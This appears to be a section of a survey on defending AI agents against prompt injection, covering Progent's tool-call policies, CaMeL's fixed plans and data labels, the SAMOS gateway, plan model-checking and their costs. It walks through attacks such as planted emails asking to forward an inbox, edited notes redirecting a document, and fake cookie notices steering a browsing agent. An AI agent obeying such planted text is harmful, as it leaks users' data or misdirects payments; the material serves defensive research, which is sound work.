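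### Rules on the arguments of a tool call

A key that allows an agent to send email usually allows it to email anyone. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness component that checks the details of each tool call, such as the recipient. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on that tool's arguments. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the component blocks any call that matches no rule.

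Since each task needs different permissions, a language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. The changes are a risk, because the model reads tool results that an attacker may have written. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

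meaning that it allows nothing the old policy did not. A solver, a program that decides such logical questions exactly, makes the comparison. Progent applies a narrowing automatically and holds any expansion for approval.

In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email with this week's tasks says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes letting the agent read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post to Slack. This expands the policy, so it needs approval. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model narrows the rule to messages for that name, which doesn't need approval.

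One of the recent emails then tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools both the agent and the model that writes the rules, permission to send email would be a new expansion. If the approver refuses it, the call fails, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

In tests with GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions, and when a person reviewed these and the first policy, the attack success rate there fell to zero.

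The 1.0% came from a model writing sensible rules and the harness enforcing them, not from the guarantee. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the software accept every expansion, so the solver's check stopped nothing in those runs. The attacks were also fixed, and an attacker who knew about the rule-writing model could improve on them. An unattended agent can get the guarantee by refusing every expansion, but it would then fail some honest tasks, including the one with Alice's email.

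*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent for depending on complete and correct policies, since people often make mistakes when writing them by hand. A model can make mistakes too. Suppose the user asks the agent to email Bob at an address in a file, and the first policy allows email to any recipient because nobody knows the address yet. If an attacker has changed the file, the model may narrow the rule to the attacker's address. Progent would apply that change automatically, because its comparison of the old and new rules does not check where the address came from.

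### A plan written before the agent reads anything

Planted text can redirect an ordinary agent because the model chooses each step after reading the results of the last. In CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, a model called the planner sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan in advance as a short program. Another model, the reader, handles emails, files and web pages. It has no tools and can only return values, such as an address or a date. An ordinary program called the interpreter carries out the plan and passes the values from step to step without showing them to the planner.

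An attacker who controls an email can therefore fool the reader but can't add a step to the plan, so the email can't cause a payment if the plan doesn't contain one.

Willison proposed the split between the two models in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that the DeepMind team found in his design. A user might ask an agent to send Bob a document, where both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The plan is correct and stays fixed. But the model that reads the notes has to get the address from them, and an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The agent then carries out the step the user asked for, but sends the document to the attacker.

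### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL closes this gap by attaching a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its label, so an address taken from an untrusted file is untrusted too. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the tool, its arguments and their labels against a policy, and allows or refuses the call. The table shows the attempted theft of Bob's document step by step.

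| Step | What the planted text can achieve | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The planner writes the plan | Nothing | The planner reads only the user's request |
| The interpreter fetches the notes | It enters the system as data | The interpreter labels the notes as untrusted |
| The reader extracts the address and the document's name | It makes the reader return the attacker's address | The reader has no tools, and the address inherits the notes' label |
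| The interpreter fetches the document | Nothing more | The document carries its own label, listing who may read it |
| The interpreter prepares to send the document | It would deliver the document to the attacker | The policy refuses an untrusted recipient, or asks the user |

Only the last check stops the theft. It also blocks the legitimate task if Bob is not already a trusted contact, because his real address comes from the same notes and has the same label. A user who is present can confirm the address, but an unattended agent has to leave the document unsent.

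*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, labels whole tools instead of single values. Its system, SAMOS, is a gateway between the agent and its MCP servers, so every tool call passes through it. A developer or administrator marks each tool as reading from and writing to places of high or low confidentiality, and the gateway tracks the confidentiality level of the whole session.

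Ntousakis works through how this gateway handles the GitHub leak of May 2025. When the agent lists the issues on the public repository, the gateway marks the session as public. The agent then reads the planted issue and follows its instructions by trying to open a private repository. The gateway refuses, because a session that has taken in public material may not read confidential data. SAMOS therefore stops the attack before the agent reads the private data, whereas CaMeL would let the agent read it and then block the attempt to send it.

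This requires the gateway to know that the repository is private, but GitHub's file-reading tool opens files from both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests having the tool report the confidentiality of what it read, or splitting it into one tool for public files and another for private ones. The thesis demonstrates SAMOS only on this case and gives no success rates.

The approach is simple to add because neither the agent nor the model has to change. But people must label every tool by hand, and two levels can't distinguish a salary list from a draft press release. The block would also affect a developer who wants help with a public bug report that depends on private notes. For tasks that mix public and private data, Ntousakis proposes using a separate agent and session for the public part. The labels cover only confidentiality, so they don't stop a hijacked agent from deleting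 data.

### Checking the whole plan

CaMeL's policies run when the agent makes a call, so the agent may do hours of work before it reaches a forbidden step. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the plan before anything runs. Their program turns the plan into a map of every state it could pass through, marks which values come from untrusted sources, and hands the map to a model checker, a tool that tests whether a rule holds on every path. One rule reads

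AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)),

where AG means "in every state on every path". In words, the agent must never send money if the recipient or the amount derives from untrusted text.

Checking plans against rules suits tool chains because a rule can cover the order of steps as well as single calls. For example, a company could require an agent to get the security team's approval before isolating a computer from the network, or to eventually close every ticket it opens. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending sequence of steps, and the planner can try to repair the plan.

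Nikolaou and colleagues treat every loop as if it might run any number of times, which keeps the map finite. This catches violations in long loops but also blocks some safe plans. Rules that depend on an actual value, such as whether a particular person may read a document, still can't be checked until the agent runs.

### What fixed plans and labels cost

These designs give up flexibility on purpose. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, whose patterns for agents "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". An agent with a fixed plan can't do a task whose steps are written in the material it processes. CaMeL couldn't carry out Alice's list in the Progent example, because the planner would have to read her email to know what to do.

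Planning in advance is hardest for agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking, since they normally decide each step from what they see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that writes complete plans for such tasks beforehand, with branches for what might appear on the screen. An average plan had 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with about five calls and 52 lines on AgentDojo.

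They tested the method on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and report that it keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Judging by the arithmetic, the table shows results on tasks that each agent had already solved without the fixed plan.

| Attempts allowed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (109 tasks) | OpenCUA-32B (76 tasks) | UI-TARS-1.5-7B (60 tasks) |
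|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4% | 28.9% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 52.3% | 48.7% | 58.3% |
| 5 | 56.9% | 63.2% | 65.0% |

An unattended agent usually gets one attempt, because trying again to send a message or place an order has its own consequences. With one attempt, the protected Claude agent completed little more than a quarter of the tasks that the unprotected one had completed. Protection doesn't account for all of this loss, since an unprotected agent would also fail some of these tasks if it tried them again. However, the researchers limited the unprotected Claude agent to 15 steps per task, and it scored 37.7% instead of the published 58.1%, so the gap to a normally configured agent could be wider.

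Foerster and colleagues also report that fixed plans improved small open models by up to 19%. That figure comes from comparing the fixed plan's 29.0% over three attempts with the unprotected agent's 24.4%. With one attempt, and counting the same 30 tasks that the benchmark treats as solved by default, the fixed plan scores about 22%.

The overhead depends heavily on the design. A single plan in the style of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. The same team's adaptation of Fides, which hides tool results from the planner but consults the planner again after every step, used 29.6 times as many. The researchers left labels and policies out of both measurements. According to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), existing ways of tracking data flows slow agents down so much that they are hard to use where quick responses matter.

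There is no such figure for the work of writing policies. The DeepMind team lists this work as a limitation of CaMeL, along with the fatigue of users who have to approve the exceptions. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

### What an attacker can still do

A fixed plan stops an attacker from adding actions but not from choosing among those already in it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A careful plan for browsing the web includes a branch for closing cookie notices. The researchers placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the reader reported a notice. The agent followed its plan and clicked, which took it to a site the attacker chose.

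They tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the reader had reported. The fake notice got past the code comparison in some advertisement formats, and the second model couldn't reliably tell fake notices from real ones without also blocking legitimate tasks. An image with specially altered pixels defeated both defences. The second model also raised total token use to 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent. Labels would help little here, because a policy can cover "send email to this address" but not "click at this point on the screen".

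An attacker can also cause harm through actions the rules allow. If an agent may choose a hotel and book it, an attacker can plant text that makes one hotel look better than the rest, and the booking will still be a permitted call for a permitted amount. Shi and colleagues place this kind of manipulation outside Progent's scope. In their Slack example, the final rule fixed the recipient but allowed any message, so planted text could still have put false claims into the summary.

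CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it is vulnerable when that request contains an attacker's instructions. If the employee in Anthropic's exercise had pasted the same prompt into a system like CaMeL, the planner would probably have included the theft in its plan, and the fixed plan would then have protected the attacker's steps from interference. A policy on the credentials file or a block on the outgoing request could still have stopped the theft. The same applies to a setup like Cline's, where a stranger's issue title went directly into the prompt.

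Some attacks succeed without the agent taking any forbidden action. If a planted web page leads the agent to put a false payment address in its report, the owner may pay the attacker. Checks on the agent's tool calls can't stop that payment because a person makes it.
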